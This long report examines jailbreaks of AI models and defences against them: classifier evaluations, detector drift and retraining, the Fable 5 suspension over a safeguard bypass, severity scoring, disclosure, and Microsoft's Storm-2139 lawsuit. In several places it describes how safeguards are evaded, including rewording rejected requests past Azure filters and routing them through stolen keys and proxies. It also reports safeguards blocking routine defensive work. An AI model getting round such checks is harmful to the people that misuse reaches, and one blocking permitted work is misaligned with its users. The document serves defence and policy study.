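A serious vulnerability here is an attack that gets a model to answer more than five of eight forbidden questions with at least half the detail an unrestricted model would give. The clearest success is the reduction in extra computing. Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the classifiers add roughly 1% to the computing needed to run Claude Opus 4, which makes it much easier to leave them on for everyone.

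Refusals fell by a little under a third, from 0.073% of traffic for the first-generation system in the table to 0.05%. Anthropic reports a larger drop, 87%, because it compares the 0.05% with the 0.38% from the first paper.

The gain in robustness is also uncertain because testers found only one serious vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts on the final version. At the first generation's rate, they would have found 3.7 on average, but would still have had about a 12% chance of finding one or none. The tests also used different Claude models, questions and rewards.

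No participant in the reward programme found a universal jailbreak for the final version or the previous one, but experts outside the programme did find one for the previous version, with substantial effort and automated tools. A lack of successful reports is therefore weak evidence that a system is safe from a determined attacker. The published tests cover only weapons of mass destruction, so a classifier trained to block help with those weapons may do nothing to stop a tool that writes scams.

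### How quickly a fixed detector goes out of date

Jailbreaks change after a classifier's training ends. *JAILBREAKSOVERTIME* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) measures the effect using about 3,900 jailbreak attempts and 19,650 harmless requests from February to December 2023. About 900 of the jailbreaks came from Shen and colleagues' collection. Piet and colleagues relabelled these by hand because many prompts in that collection were story scenarios or worked for only one purpose.

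The other 3,000 came from JailbreakChat, the website where users voted on prompts. Archived copies of the site showed how the votes had changed, but not how often people used each prompt, so the researchers estimated usage. They assumed that beginners choose the prompts with the most votes and that experienced users choose those gaining votes fastest. For each day, they drew ten prompts at random, with each draw equally likely to represent a beginner or an experienced user, and attached a different harmful request to each.

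A detector trained on the first month of data missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later. With the false alarm rate held at 0.1%, it caught 95.8% over the rest of the period. A detector retrained every week caught 99.7%, so weekly retraining cut missed jailbreaks by more than 90%.

The weekly retraining needed no new human labels. The detector labelled each week's requests itself, trained on those labels, and did as well as one retrained on human labels. This worked because jailbreaks changed slowly enough for the old detector to recognise most of the new ones. It worked less well when the researchers had labelled only the first week by hand. At a false alarm rate of 0.3%, that detector caught 97.3% of jailbreaks, compared with 99.8% for one given human labels throughout.

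The test was probably easier than real use. The 3,000 attempts from JailbreakChat used only 76 different prompts, about 40 times each on average, so the retrained detector had often seen the same prompt before. That is realistic for a prompt collection or a custom chatbot, whose users all send the same text, but not for a generator that writes new attempts. The researchers also assumed that attackers weren't trying to evade the detector. An attacker who knew the detector was retrained on its own labels might try to feed it misleading examples.

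Piet and colleagues also tested two kinds of automated attack that the detector had never seen. Among attempts that drew a harmful answer, the retrained detector caught only 10% of one kind and 14% of the other. A second method, active monitoring, caught 51% and 79%. When the model gives a harmful answer, this method separates the suspected jailbreak from the request and tries it with ten other harmful requests. If the model's answers cover at least five kinds of harm, the method treats the text as a universal jailbreak.

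Active monitoring works even when a jailbreak looks unfamiliar because it tests what the jailbreak does. But it can act only after the model has given a harmful answer, and it raised false alarms on 1% of harmless requests. Piet and colleagues suggest using it to flag new techniques for human analysts, who can add examples to the main detector's training data.

### Learning from a few examples

An operator may have seen a new jailbreak only once or twice. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested whether this is enough to block it. They took one successful example of each of six types of attack and had a language model write up to 1,000 imitations of each. They then trained a classifier on the imitations and on harmless requests.

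Averaged over three models that are now old, training with imitations of the attacks reduced the success rate of the original attacks by 99.6% and of new variants by 93.6%. Refusals of harmless requests rose only slightly. After training without the imitations, the average success rate across originals and variants was 12%, compared with about 1.3% with all of them. A simpler defence, which looked for patterns of characters, did well against the original attacks but much worse against variants. An operator that only bans the exact text of a popular jailbreak should therefore expect reworded copies to get through, as some did after OpenAI's update in November 2023.

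*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated system in a live product from the Chinese security company Sangfor. When staff confirm a new threat, the system writes about 4,000 training examples, keeps mainly those that the current classifier mislabels or labels with low confidence, and trains a new version. Each round takes 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of human work, compared with the 40 to 90 hours staff used to need.

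Between April and June 2026, the system dealt with 14 of 15 new threats on its own. Some of the improvement came from fewer false alarms. Sangfor's original classifier caught 97% of attacks that used a new type of role-play jailbreak, but it blocked 67% of harmless requests in the same test. After retraining, it caught about 98% of the attacks and blocked fewer than 2% of the harmless requests. An operator that counted only missed attacks would have seen little reason to retrain it.

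Several of the researchers work for Sangfor or did the research there as interns, and most of the tests for new threats used the company's own traffic. However, the updated classifier also did well on versions of three published attacks that weren't part of its training. The 16 to 24 hours don't include the time it takes to discover a threat and collect at least 30 examples. Staff still confirm each threat before training begins, partly to stop attackers from feeding the system bad data.

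The system handled every threat except one, which used a language with little training material. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) reports similar trouble with Zulu for another classifier that learns from new attacks. That classifier usually needed only two small updates to reach its best result on a new attack, but sometimes needed as many as 38. A provider with users around the world may therefore protect conversations in English quickly while leaving a gap in other languages that a tool maker can exploit.

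Peng and colleagues acknowledge that a fast response isn't enough when a single answer could cause great harm. The same is true of the delays that Clymer and colleagues measure. Even when the harm is smaller, a customer who has already received a working phishing email from a jailbreak tool can still send it after the operator blocks the technique the next day.

### The suspension of Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, with a larger safety margin than any of its earlier models. On June 12, the U.S. government used export controls to bar foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including those inside the United States and those working for Anthropic. The company couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

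The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. Their prompts led the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic’s Mythos, Fable* reports that officials feared jailbreaks would give people access to the model's more dangerous hacking abilities, and that Amazon's findings convinced them this was about to happen.

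The government didn't publish the order or its reasons. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* identified a 2018 law as the most likely legal basis. That law lets the Commerce Department privately tell a company that it needs an export licence. The department had often used this power for computer chips, but Just Security called the breadth of the Anthropic order unprecedented.

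Anthropic argued that the bypass was narrow and minor. It said that the vulnerabilities were relatively simple, and that applying a standard of recalling models over such findings to everyone would essentially stop all new releases by leading developers. It later found that several less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, including Haiku 4.5, one of its small models, could write the same demonstration code.

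Those tests are good evidence that this use of the technique helped attackers little. They don't rule out the possibility the government feared, that a similar technique might reach abilities only Fable 5 had. Anthropic's best evidence against this was that the company, governments and outside testers had spent thousands of hours testing the safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak. Officials may have had other evidence, but they didn't make any public.

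Anthropic called the technique in Amazon's paper a minor jailbreak. Katie Moussouris, the security executive who read the paper at Anthropic's request, went further. Ma (2026), in *‘It’s not a jailbreak’*, quotes her as saying that the researchers had used "Defense Oriented Prompting" to get help that defenders need. Her description of the output is fair, but Anthropic's label is more accurate because the technique got Fable 5 to do something its safeguards normally blocked.

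Others criticised how the government had acted. Christopher Padilla, a former Commerce Department official, said the episode showed "the risks of ad hoc, transactional policymaking", according to CyberScoop. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) objected that shutting out allies and foreign safety institutes left everyone with less evidence. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that AI companies might become less willing to discuss vulnerabilities with officials.

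Anthropic trained a new classifier that, by its account, blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time but also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. CyberScoop reports that even before this change, some security professionals had complained that Fable 5's safeguards blocked much routine defensive work. Anthropic gives no figure for the extra false alarms, so outsiders can't judge whether the tradeoff was worthwhile. It also doesn't say how often the classifier blocks variants of the technique.

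When the classifier blocks a request, Anthropic tells the user and sends the request to Opus 4.8 instead. In Anthropic's tests, Opus 4.8 was one of the models that could find the same vulnerabilities, so someone using Amazon's technique might still get much the same help. This fits Anthropic's view that the bypass was minor, but it also means the new classifier probably did little to reduce the risk from that technique.

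The government partly lifted the restrictions on June 26, when it allowed a group of U.S. organisations to use Mythos 5. It removed the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 became publicly available again the next day. According to Anthropic, testers at the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation agreed that both the old and the new safeguards were extraordinarily strong. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that officials had worked with the company to "analyze and approve" Fable 5.

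Anthropic also had reasons to settle that were unrelated to the technique. It was preparing to sell shares to the public, and open hostility with the administration could have disrupted the sale, as Bove (2026) notes in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. The stricter classifier therefore doesn't show that Anthropic had changed its mind about the danger. The 18 days between the order and its removal include the negotiations, so they are a poor measure of how fast a provider can fix a jailbreak.

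### Scoring how serious a jailbreak is

The dispute was partly about how to judge a jailbreak's severity, which the AI industry had no agreed way to do. Anthropic then published its draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level should be several times more serious than the one below.

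An assessor scores a technique on four axes: capability gain beyond existing tools, breadth across different tasks, ease of weaponization (how little effort and skill an attack takes) and discoverability (how easily an attacker can obtain the technique). The sum of the scores determines a provisional level, which the assessor can raise for special reasons but can't lower.

A technique might get a model to find flaws in several kinds of software, but only after careful prompting and many attempts. The technique's scores could change as it spreads, even if the model's answers stay the same.

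| Axis | Private report to the provider | Public forum post | Packaged tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Breadth | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Ease of weaponization | Low, because the technique takes skill and patience | Perhaps a little higher, if the post includes clear instructions | Higher, because the software does the prompting and the retries |
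| Discoverability | Zero, if a trusted reporter keeps it confidential | Full score | Full score, if the tool makes the technique public |

An operator that rated a private report of a technique as minor should rate the technique again when a tool that uses it appears. The draft is less clear about a paid service that hides its prompt. Discoverability refers to obtaining the technique, but these customers can use the jailbreak without being able to read it. It would make more sense for discoverability to include access to the tool, since an attacker needs only the result.

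A jailbreak tool that provides no capability gain scores CJS-0, however well packaged, convenient or popular it is. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let someone find the flaw before anyone else would have been severe, but the same jailbreak would rate CJS-0 today because every scanner can detect the flaw.

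This rule keeps operators from treating every bypass as an emergency. But if one company releases a powerful model with weak safeguards, jailbreaks of everyone else's models become less severe on the scale, even though attackers now have more ways to get the same help. Anthropic also has an interest in the rule. By its account of the tests on other models, Amazon's technique would seem to offer no capability gain and so rate CJS-0. That may well be right, but the rating would be more convincing from someone other than the model's provider.

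The scale covers only cybersecurity, so a tool that writes romance scams or makes sexual images of real people could do great harm without receiving a rating.

### Rewards and coordinated disclosure

Reward programmes can help an operator learn of a technique sooner, since they give people who find jailbreaks a reason to report them instead of posting or selling them. Anthropic paid $95,000 in its first test of Constitutional Classifiers, including nearly $3,000 for answering surveys. It also promises to begin preliminary countermeasures as soon as it confirms a jailbreak of the most severe kind, and is setting up a team to watch its main reporting channels around the clock.

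The design of a reward affects which attacks people look for. In Anthropic's first test, participants earned money once an answer had half the detail of an unrestricted model's. Many of the best reports met this threshold with long, rambling answers or by rewording the question until it was nearly harmless. Sharma and colleagues concluded that these participants had mostly beaten the grading system rather than the classifiers. Better-paid participants might also have looked for stronger attacks. A programme that pays only for universal jailbreaks will miss many of the narrow ones that a phishing tool could use.

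Rewards also help only if honest testers find the same techniques as abusers. Peng and colleagues think monitoring and rewards work best when most people who discover jailbreaks are well-meaning and use similar methods. Honest testers are more likely to find techniques that circulate on public forums than those that a seller develops privately and has a financial reason to hide.

Reporting a technique to only one provider can leave others with the same weakness exposed. Software companies have long had a similar problem when several products share a flaw. In coordinated disclosure, the finder reports the flaw privately, the companies get time to fix it, and the details become public later. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University can contact the affected companies and arrange when to publish.

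Coordination could work well for models that run on a provider's own servers, because the provider can update its classifier for everyone at once, while a software company often has to wait for customers to install a fix. Deciding what to publish is harder, because a classifier rarely stops every variant and full details help tool makers as well as defenders. A coordinator could give the full prompts to providers and publish only the type of technique, the models affected and the date of the fix.

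A neutral coordinator might also have helped in the Fable 5 case. On the day of the order, Anthropic said the government had given it only verbal evidence of the bypass. If a coordinator had given Amazon, Anthropic and the government the same written report, they might still have disagreed about the danger, but they could have tested the technique on other models before deciding whether to suspend Fable 5.

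## What can be done about tools the operator cannot switch off?

When closing accounts doesn't stop a tool, an operator can still enforce its contracts, sue the people behind the tool or warn other companies. These measures work best against sellers who depend on a website, a supplier or a hidden identity. They do almost nothing about an open-weight model that people have already downloaded, so its developer has to guard against misuse before releasing it.

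### What the contracts require

The main providers' contracts and usage policies both ban bypassing their safeguards. Anthropic's terms forbid users to bypass "any of our systems or protective measures", and OpenAI's 2025 agreement with business customers has a similar clause. Anthropic's *Usage policy update* (2025) announced a new section on malicious attacks on computers and networks, so selling a criminal hacking tool built on Claude breaks the policy even if Claude fulfills every request without a jailbreak.

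Builders are also responsible for what their users do. Under OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), an API customer must ensure that its users follow OpenAI's documentation, and the builder of a custom GPT is responsible for its instructions and for the output based on them. Under the *Business terms*, an older OpenAI agreement, the customer was responsible for everything its users did through its product, could not permit them to break OpenAI's policies, and could not buy, sell or transfer API keys.

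Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models through its cloud service, Azure, and asks builders to do more. Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025), from the lawsuit described below, quotes a code of conduct that requires customers to put strong technical limits on what their products accept and produce, test the products thoroughly, and take steps to detect fraudulent users. Microsoft can check whether a product has any limits, so it doesn't have to rely only on a promise to follow the rules, which a dishonest builder could easily make.

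If a customer breaches the terms, the provider can cut off access. OpenAI's older terms gave a customer 30 days to fix a serious breach before OpenAI could terminate the agreement for it, but OpenAI could act sooner to prevent a credible risk of harm. The customer also had to cover OpenAI's costs if someone else brought a claim over use that broke the rules. Under the current service terms, OpenAI promises to protect API customers against certain copyright claims, but not if the customer or its users disabled or ignored relevant safety features.

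An established company has good reason to fear these penalties, but an anonymous seller may lose only the account. OpenAI's new approval rule for services that resell direct access has a similar weakness, because it exempts applications that only use OpenAI's models to power their features. The exemption is necessary, since otherwise every travel assistant would need approval, but it lets the seller of a wrapper claim to be making an ordinary application.

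Contracts also bind only the people who accept them, and someone using a stolen API key has usually not accepted one. Microsoft faced this problem in 2024.

### Microsoft's case against Storm-2139

In July 2024, Microsoft found that someone was using a customer's stolen API key to make sexualised images of celebrities. Staff revoked the key, but more stolen keys, which their owners had left exposed on a public platform, soon appeared on an anonymous message board. Microsoft named the group behind the scheme Storm-2139.

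According to the complaint, the group supplied a program, available to anyone on a public web page, with a simple form for requesting images from DALL-E, OpenAI's image generator. It also supplied a reverse proxy, a server that relays messages between users and a service. Together, the program and proxy sent requests to Azure with the stolen keys and returned the images, so the requests appeared to come from paying customers. The program also reported when Azure's filters had rejected a request, which helped users work out how to get past them. Microsoft alleges that the group made thousands of harmful images.

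Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) divides the network into creators who wrote the tools, providers who adapted and supplied them, and users. Providers often offered several levels of service at different prices. These services resembled the paid wrappers described earlier, except that the victims of the theft paid for the model.

Microsoft sued ten unidentified people in a federal court in Virginia. Law360's *Microsoft Corporation v. Does 4-10 Operating an Azure Abuse Network* (2024) dates the case to December 19, 2024. The court allowed Microsoft to seize a website that the group relied on, and unsealed the papers in January 2025. Masada wrote in *Taking legal action to protect the public from abusive AI-generated content* that the seizure would help the company learn who ran the operation and how it made money.

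The publicity also produced evidence, as members of the group began blaming one another and some suspected members emailed Microsoft's lawyers. One anonymous message described a proxy with more than 3,500 users, though Microsoft doesn't say whether it confirmed the number. Others posted the lawyers' names, personal details and photographs, so bringing such a case can put the lawyers at personal risk.

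On February 27, 2025, Microsoft named four people it accuses of developing or supplying the tools: Arian Yadegarnia of Iran, Alan Krysiak of the United Kingdom, Ricky Yuen of Hong Kong and Phát Phùng Tấn of Vietnam. It had also identified suspects in Illinois and Florida but withheld their names to avoid interfering with possible criminal investigations. For a similar reason, it dropped its civil claims against the one in Illinois but kept the right to bring them again.

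The accusations against Storm-2139 remain unproven in Microsoft's public record. *Disrupting cyberthreats since 2008*, Microsoft's list of cases through June 2026, reports that the company seized the group's domains but mentions no judgment or arrest. Its entries for two phishing services do report arrests in Nigeria and prison sentences in Egypt. The Egyptian sentences came 15 months after Microsoft acted against the service involved, so a criminal case against members of Storm-2139 could still follow.

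Microsoft describes the lawsuit as a powerful deterrent. The group's panic supports this to some extent, but frightened people may only become more careful. The complaint mostly attributes the end of the Azure abuse to a simpler measure, cancelling and replacing the stolen credentials. It alleges that the group would otherwise have kept using them after September 2024. The lawsuit, which came three months later, gave Microsoft control of the website and the names of some of the people involved, which replacing credentials could not provide.

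Suing absent defendants rarely recovers money. Bloomberg Law's *Spotify, Publishers Win $322 Million From Illicit Liberian Site* (2026) describes a judgment against Anna's Archive, an online library of pirated material that never appeared in court. About $300 million of it was for circumventing Spotify's technical protection. The winners are unlikely to collect, but the court also ordered hosting companies and internet providers to shut the sites down. A similar order against a jailbreak tool's suppliers could help, because they are easier to find than its maker and more likely to obey.

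### Which laws reach a toolmaker?

Microsoft's complaint makes seven claims. Its accusations cover five suppliers, including one unnamed person in Austria, and seven unnamed users.

| Claim | What Microsoft alleges | Suppliers accused | Users accused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer Fraud and Abuse Act | Entering Microsoft's computers without authorisation | All but Yuen | All seven |
| Digital Millennium Copyright Act, circumvention | Getting around the access controls on copyrighted software | All but Yuen | All seven |
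| Digital Millennium Copyright Act, trafficking | Supplying technology designed mainly for circumvention | All five | None |
| Lanham Act | Distributing images whose hidden data named Microsoft as the source | All but Yuen | The four who made harmful images |
| Racketeering law | Running a joint enterprise through fraud | All five | The four who made harmful images |
| Trespass to chattels | Interfering with Microsoft's computers | All but Yuen | All seven |
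| Tortious interference | Misusing the contracts and funds of Microsoft's customers | All but Yuen | All seven |

Microsoft accuses Yuen of maintaining a version of the proxy for Google's cloud service, with what appear to be stolen Google keys. It doesn't accuse Yuen of accessing Azure, so only the trafficking and racketeering claims apply to Yuen. A toolmaker who never accesses a provider's computers can therefore be much harder for that provider to sue than the tool's users.

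The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act is the main US law against hacking. Microsoft used it even against three users who apparently made no prohibited images, because the claim depends on entering without permission. This works better against people who use stolen keys than against people who jailbreak a model through their own accounts, since the latter have permission to use it. In *Van Buren v. United States*, a 2021 case about a police officer who misused a database, the Supreme Court ruled that the Act doesn't cover people who obtain information they are entitled to reach, even for an improper purpose. A provider could reply that its safeguards put some parts of the model off limits, but it would have to persuade a court that a model's refusal restricts access in the way a locked file does.

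The Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) has separate rules for people who get around a technical lock on a copyrighted work and people who supply the means to do so, which makes it the most promising of these laws against toolmakers. Microsoft seeks between $200 and $2,500 for each of at least 2,500 violations, as an alternative to proving its actual losses. For 2,500 violations, that would be between $500,000 and $6.25 million on each of the two DMCA claims.

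The DMCA is hard to apply to jailbreaks because it protects copyrighted works, while a model's safeguards exist to stop harmful answers. Microsoft argues that its filters and the programs behind Azure are themselves copyrighted software, so someone who defeats a filter gains access to parts of the software that would otherwise be closed. Its argument about stolen keys is much stronger, because a key works like a password. Since Microsoft relies on both arguments, even a victory might not settle whether a jailbreak alone breaks the law.

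A ruling in a different AI case suggests how courts may approach the question. Judge Stein decided that collecting pages from a website in violation of its robots.txt file doesn't break the DMCA's circumvention rules (Sookman, 2025, *Ziff Davis v OpenAI key copyright litigation ruling*). Such a file is a request for automated programs to stay away, and it doesn't block them. A ban on jailbreaking in a provider's terms looks similar. A classifier that stops an answer is more like a barrier, but it would still have to control access to a copyrighted work for the rules to apply.

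Other laws cover what the user does with the output. Fraud law can apply to someone who sends an AI-written phishing email. The US Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a crime to publish certain intimate images without consent, including AI-made ones. These laws apply whichever tool the offender used, but a toolmaker who neither sends the email nor publishes the image may avoid conviction unless prosecutors can prove that they knowingly helped.

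A third approach is to ban a product for what it does. The European Union's ban on AI "nudification" apps, part of its AI Act, began to apply on December 2, 2026. It also covers AI-generated child sexual abuse material, according to the European Commission's announcement. Under such a ban, an authority doesn't need to find a stolen key or show that the seller circumvented anything, whether the app runs on a jailbroken commercial model or an open-weight one.

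Such a ban suits a product with one clearly harmful purpose. A similar ban on general jailbreak tools would be harder to write because red-teamers need them too. A ban on all software that bypasses AI safeguards would cover SpecterOps' testing program as well as Kriminal. An exception for authorised testing would help, but sellers could pretend to qualify. Any European law would also be hard to enforce against an anonymous seller abroad, so app stores, hosts and payment companies would again have to do much of the enforcement.

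### Protection for good-faith researchers

Researchers who test a model without permission face some of the same legal risks as the people they are trying to stop. They may also have to choose between reporting a serious weakness and keeping their account, which gives them a reason to stay quiet. If they do, the provider is left to discover the weakness when someone abuses it.

Since 2022, the US Justice Department's policy has been not to prosecute good-faith security research under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. The policy doesn't stop a company from suing, and testing a chatbot for bias or dangerous advice may not count as security research.

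In the US Copyright Office's 2024 review of DMCA exemptions, researchers asked for explicit permission to circumvent technical protection in order to study the trustworthiness of generative AI. The Office recommended against it, and the Librarian of Congress followed the recommendation that October. The Office accepted that the research was valuable, but concluded that the researchers' problems came mainly from companies' control over their own services. A DMCA exemption can't prevent a provider from closing a researcher's account.

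That reasoning is sound about accounts, but researchers still lacked the assurance they wanted about lawsuits. An exemption would also have had a limited effect on tools, because the exemptions from this review cover people who circumvent a lock, not those who supply others with the means to do so. A researcher might have been free to run a test but not to share the program. The next regular review is due to finish in 2027.

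Companies can solve the account problem themselves. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) proposed that providers promise not to sue over good-faith research or suspend the accounts of people doing it. Independent reviewers could vet researchers so that providers wouldn't just pick the ones they favour. In January 2026 HackerOne, which runs Anthropic's reporting programme, introduced a standard promise for AI research, which covers only the systems of companies that adopt it.

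Without such a promise, researchers depend on the provider's goodwill. OpenAI reportedly banned and later reinstated the account of one well-known jailbreaker, who had a large audience that could complain. A student with the same results but no audience might not have got their account back.

The best objection to a safe harbour is that abusers would claim to be researchers. Providers can reduce this risk by making protection depend on conduct that abusers have little use for, such as reporting a technique promptly, testing no more than necessary and not selling the results. This would be fairer than deciding in advance who looks like a professional, and it would help people who have no employer to vouch for them.

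### Models that nobody can recall

A developer can't change or delete copies of an open-weight model, because the files can run without contacting the developer. The US order that took Fable 5 offline would not have affected a model on someone's computer. People can also keep using an old version after the developer releases a safer one.

Safety training offers limited protection because people can undo it, either by training the model further on answers to forbidden requests or by finding and weakening the parts that make it refuse. Classifiers don't help much either, because the person running the model can remove them.

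A licence is the developer's main legal control after release. Some licences, such as those for Meta's Llama models, prohibit certain uses, while others, such as the widely used MIT licence, allow almost anything. A restrictive licence gives a developer grounds to sue, but the developer must first find out who is using the model and for what. It is more useful against a business that openly sells a prohibited service than against someone using an altered model in private.

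Model-hosting sites such as Hugging Face have more practical power. They can remove an altered model, label it, or make users identify themselves before downloading it. Removal breaks the links in guides and makes the model harder for beginners to find. Sites also have to decide what to remove. An uncensored model can write crime fiction or help a defender test a system by generating attacks, whereas one trained to make sexual images of a real person has a much narrower purpose and an obvious victim.

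Companies that host open-weight models for customers can check requests, keep records and close accounts, much as the provider of a closed model can. These controls can reach many users, because the largest models need expensive hardware and many people rent access to them.

Developers can also leave dangerous material out of training, so that the model never learns it. The Next Web reported in October 2026 that the Chinese company Moonshot had removed cyberattack material from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro. This cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. Its predecessor had scored 33%, so the removal cancelled about a sixth of the improvement between the two models.

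Hacking is especially hard to remove from a model because it depends on general programming skill. A model with that skill can often work out an attack that was not in its training data. Subjects that depend more on specialised facts may be easier to remove. In the 2025 study *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues removed material on dangerous biology from the training data of models with 6.9 billion parameters. This caused no noticeable loss of unrelated abilities, and the models resisted attempts to restore the knowledge with up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of relevant text.

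The filtered models could still use dangerous information if someone put it in the prompt or let them search for it, so filtering is better at keeping knowledge from beginners than from people who already have the right documents. The models were also far smaller than today's best, and a larger one might infer more of what was left out of its training. Still, filtering, which has to happen before release, is one of the few safeguards that a user can't remove by deleting a piece of software.

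### Does control only move abusers elsewhere?

A strict safeguard would be useless only if nearly all abusers moved to another model and did as much harm with it as before. The most common argument against strict safeguards is that abusers will just use another model.

The effect of cutting off abusers depends on how many move to another model and how much harm each can do there, two questions that people often treat as one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a provider cuts off 1,000 abusers. If 600 move to a model that lets them do 70% as much harm and the rest give up, total harm falls by 58% (1 − 0.6 × 0.7). If all 1,000 move to an equally useful model, total harm stays the same. If 800 move to an uncensored model that makes each of them 30% more harmful and the rest give up, total harm rises by 4%, and the original provider can no longer see what they are doing.

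The second question depends partly on how good the alternatives are. In December 2026, Sebastian Raschka, who writes about AI research, calculated that the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed model. He used benchmark scores from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. If open models improve at a new ability as quickly as they do in general, a safeguard on that ability may keep it from determined abusers for only about three months.

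Open models may still be behind the best closed models. On October 16 the research group Epoch AI estimated that they were six to seven months behind in cybersecurity. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro a week later, so the gap may since have narrowed, despite the material Moonshot removed. Raschka's comparison leaves out models that companies have restricted to selected partners, such as Anthropic's Mythos 5, and the best open models may be further behind those.

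How much a delay of a few months helps depends on the task. If a new model can find flaws in widely used software, defenders with early access can use the time to repair them, and an abuser who gets the same ability later will find fewer left. The delay does almost nothing against phishing emails, because models from years ago could already write them. Open-weight models also make a delay temporary, so a provider that has kept a dangerous ability out of abusers' reach for three months can't assume it will remain so.

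Closed models' cost advantage is less clear than it once was. According to The Rundown AI, Amazon's open-weight model Ergo passed 65% of the tasks on Amazon's own coding test at a tenth of the cost of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, which passed 85%. If that means a tenth of the cost per attempt, each passed task cost about 13% as much with Ergo. Ergo is a good bargain for someone who can easily check results and retry, but someone who needs the hardest tasks done, or can't recognise a wrong answer, still has a reason to prefer the stronger model.

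There is strong evidence that some people switch to other models. The unauthorised research platform that Anthropic banned sent sensitive requests to other companies' models, and the hacker Trim recommended an uncensored model for requests that Claude refused. Storm-2139 had also prepared to switch, as several of the people Microsoft named allegedly had software that worked with more than one company's models.

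A similar thing happened with image models in 2025. After pressure from payment companies, Civitai, a site for sharing these models, banned those made to imitate real people. The news site 404 Media later found more than 5,000 of the banned models on Hugging Face. The files survived the ban, but this finding doesn't show how many of their users moved to Hugging Face too.

There is also evidence that alternatives aren't good enough for everyone. Anyone could download a capable image generator in 2024, yet users of Storm-2139's tools used stolen keys and reworded rejected requests to get images from DALL-E. They may have preferred its images or not known how to set up their own model. Xanthorox's seller likewise used Gemini despite the risk of a ban. When OpenAI retired two old models, three criminal services stopped working, although their sellers could in principle have switched to another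 model.

None of this evidence shows how often blocked abusers move to other tools. Companies can see an abuser leave but usually can't see what the person does next, and those who give up leave no trace elsewhere. The cases also come mostly from investigations of persistent groups, which are more likely to move than someone who tried a jailbreak out of curiosity. The argument that controls only push abusers to other tools is therefore mostly right about professionals doing easy tasks and probably wrong about casual users. It is weakest for new and difficult abilities, at least until open models have them too.

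### What companies can share, and where antitrust law limits them

If an abuser is likely to try several providers, the providers can save each other time by sharing what they have seen. Microsoft's investigators, for example, found what appeared to be stolen Google keys. A quick warning could let Google cancel such keys before anyone used them again. Companies can also share information about types of jailbreak, network addresses and the features that link a seller's accounts.

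Companies already share some of this information. Anthropic told other AI companies about the research platform it banned, and OpenAI began one investigation after a lead from WhatsApp. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, announced in 2025 that its members had agreed to share information about weaknesses and threats. Makers of open-weight models and small hosting companies need the same warnings, but they may not belong to a group of large providers.

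Antitrust law generally prohibits competitors from agreeing on which customers to refuse. A company can warn its rivals that a certain network address is sending stolen keys, but if they all then agree to ban everyone on a shared list, a customer could argue that they had organised a boycott. A shared list would also spread mistakes, since one company's wrongful ban could leave a person without access to any major model.

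It is safer for each company to check the shared evidence against its own records and decide for itself. This is slower, but the independent check also catches errors. Companies can further reduce the legal and privacy risks by sharing technical details rather than customers' names or conversations, and by not discussing prices, release dates or business plans.

US law has offered some protection for this kind of exchange. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 exempted companies from antitrust liability when they shared information about cyber threats, including methods of defeating a security control. A jailbreak used to write malware might fit that description, but one used to make intimate images is less likely to. Congress also let the law lapse in October 2025 and then revived it only temporarily, so it is a poor basis for a permanent system.

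The Associated Press reported in September 2026 that chatbot subscribers had sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They argue that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown in AI development. The lawsuit may make the companies' lawyers more cautious about warnings of stolen keys, even though such a warning, unlike an agreement to slow development, would not restrict what the companies sell.

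Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while OpenAI's Sam Altman said that safety work needn't wait for one. *AI & Antitrust*, published by the US Chamber of Commerce in November, reports that most of the antitrust experts who responded opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. For jailbreak tools, guidance would probably be enough. Regulators could give examples of the technical information that companies may exchange and state that each company must decide for itself whom to ban.
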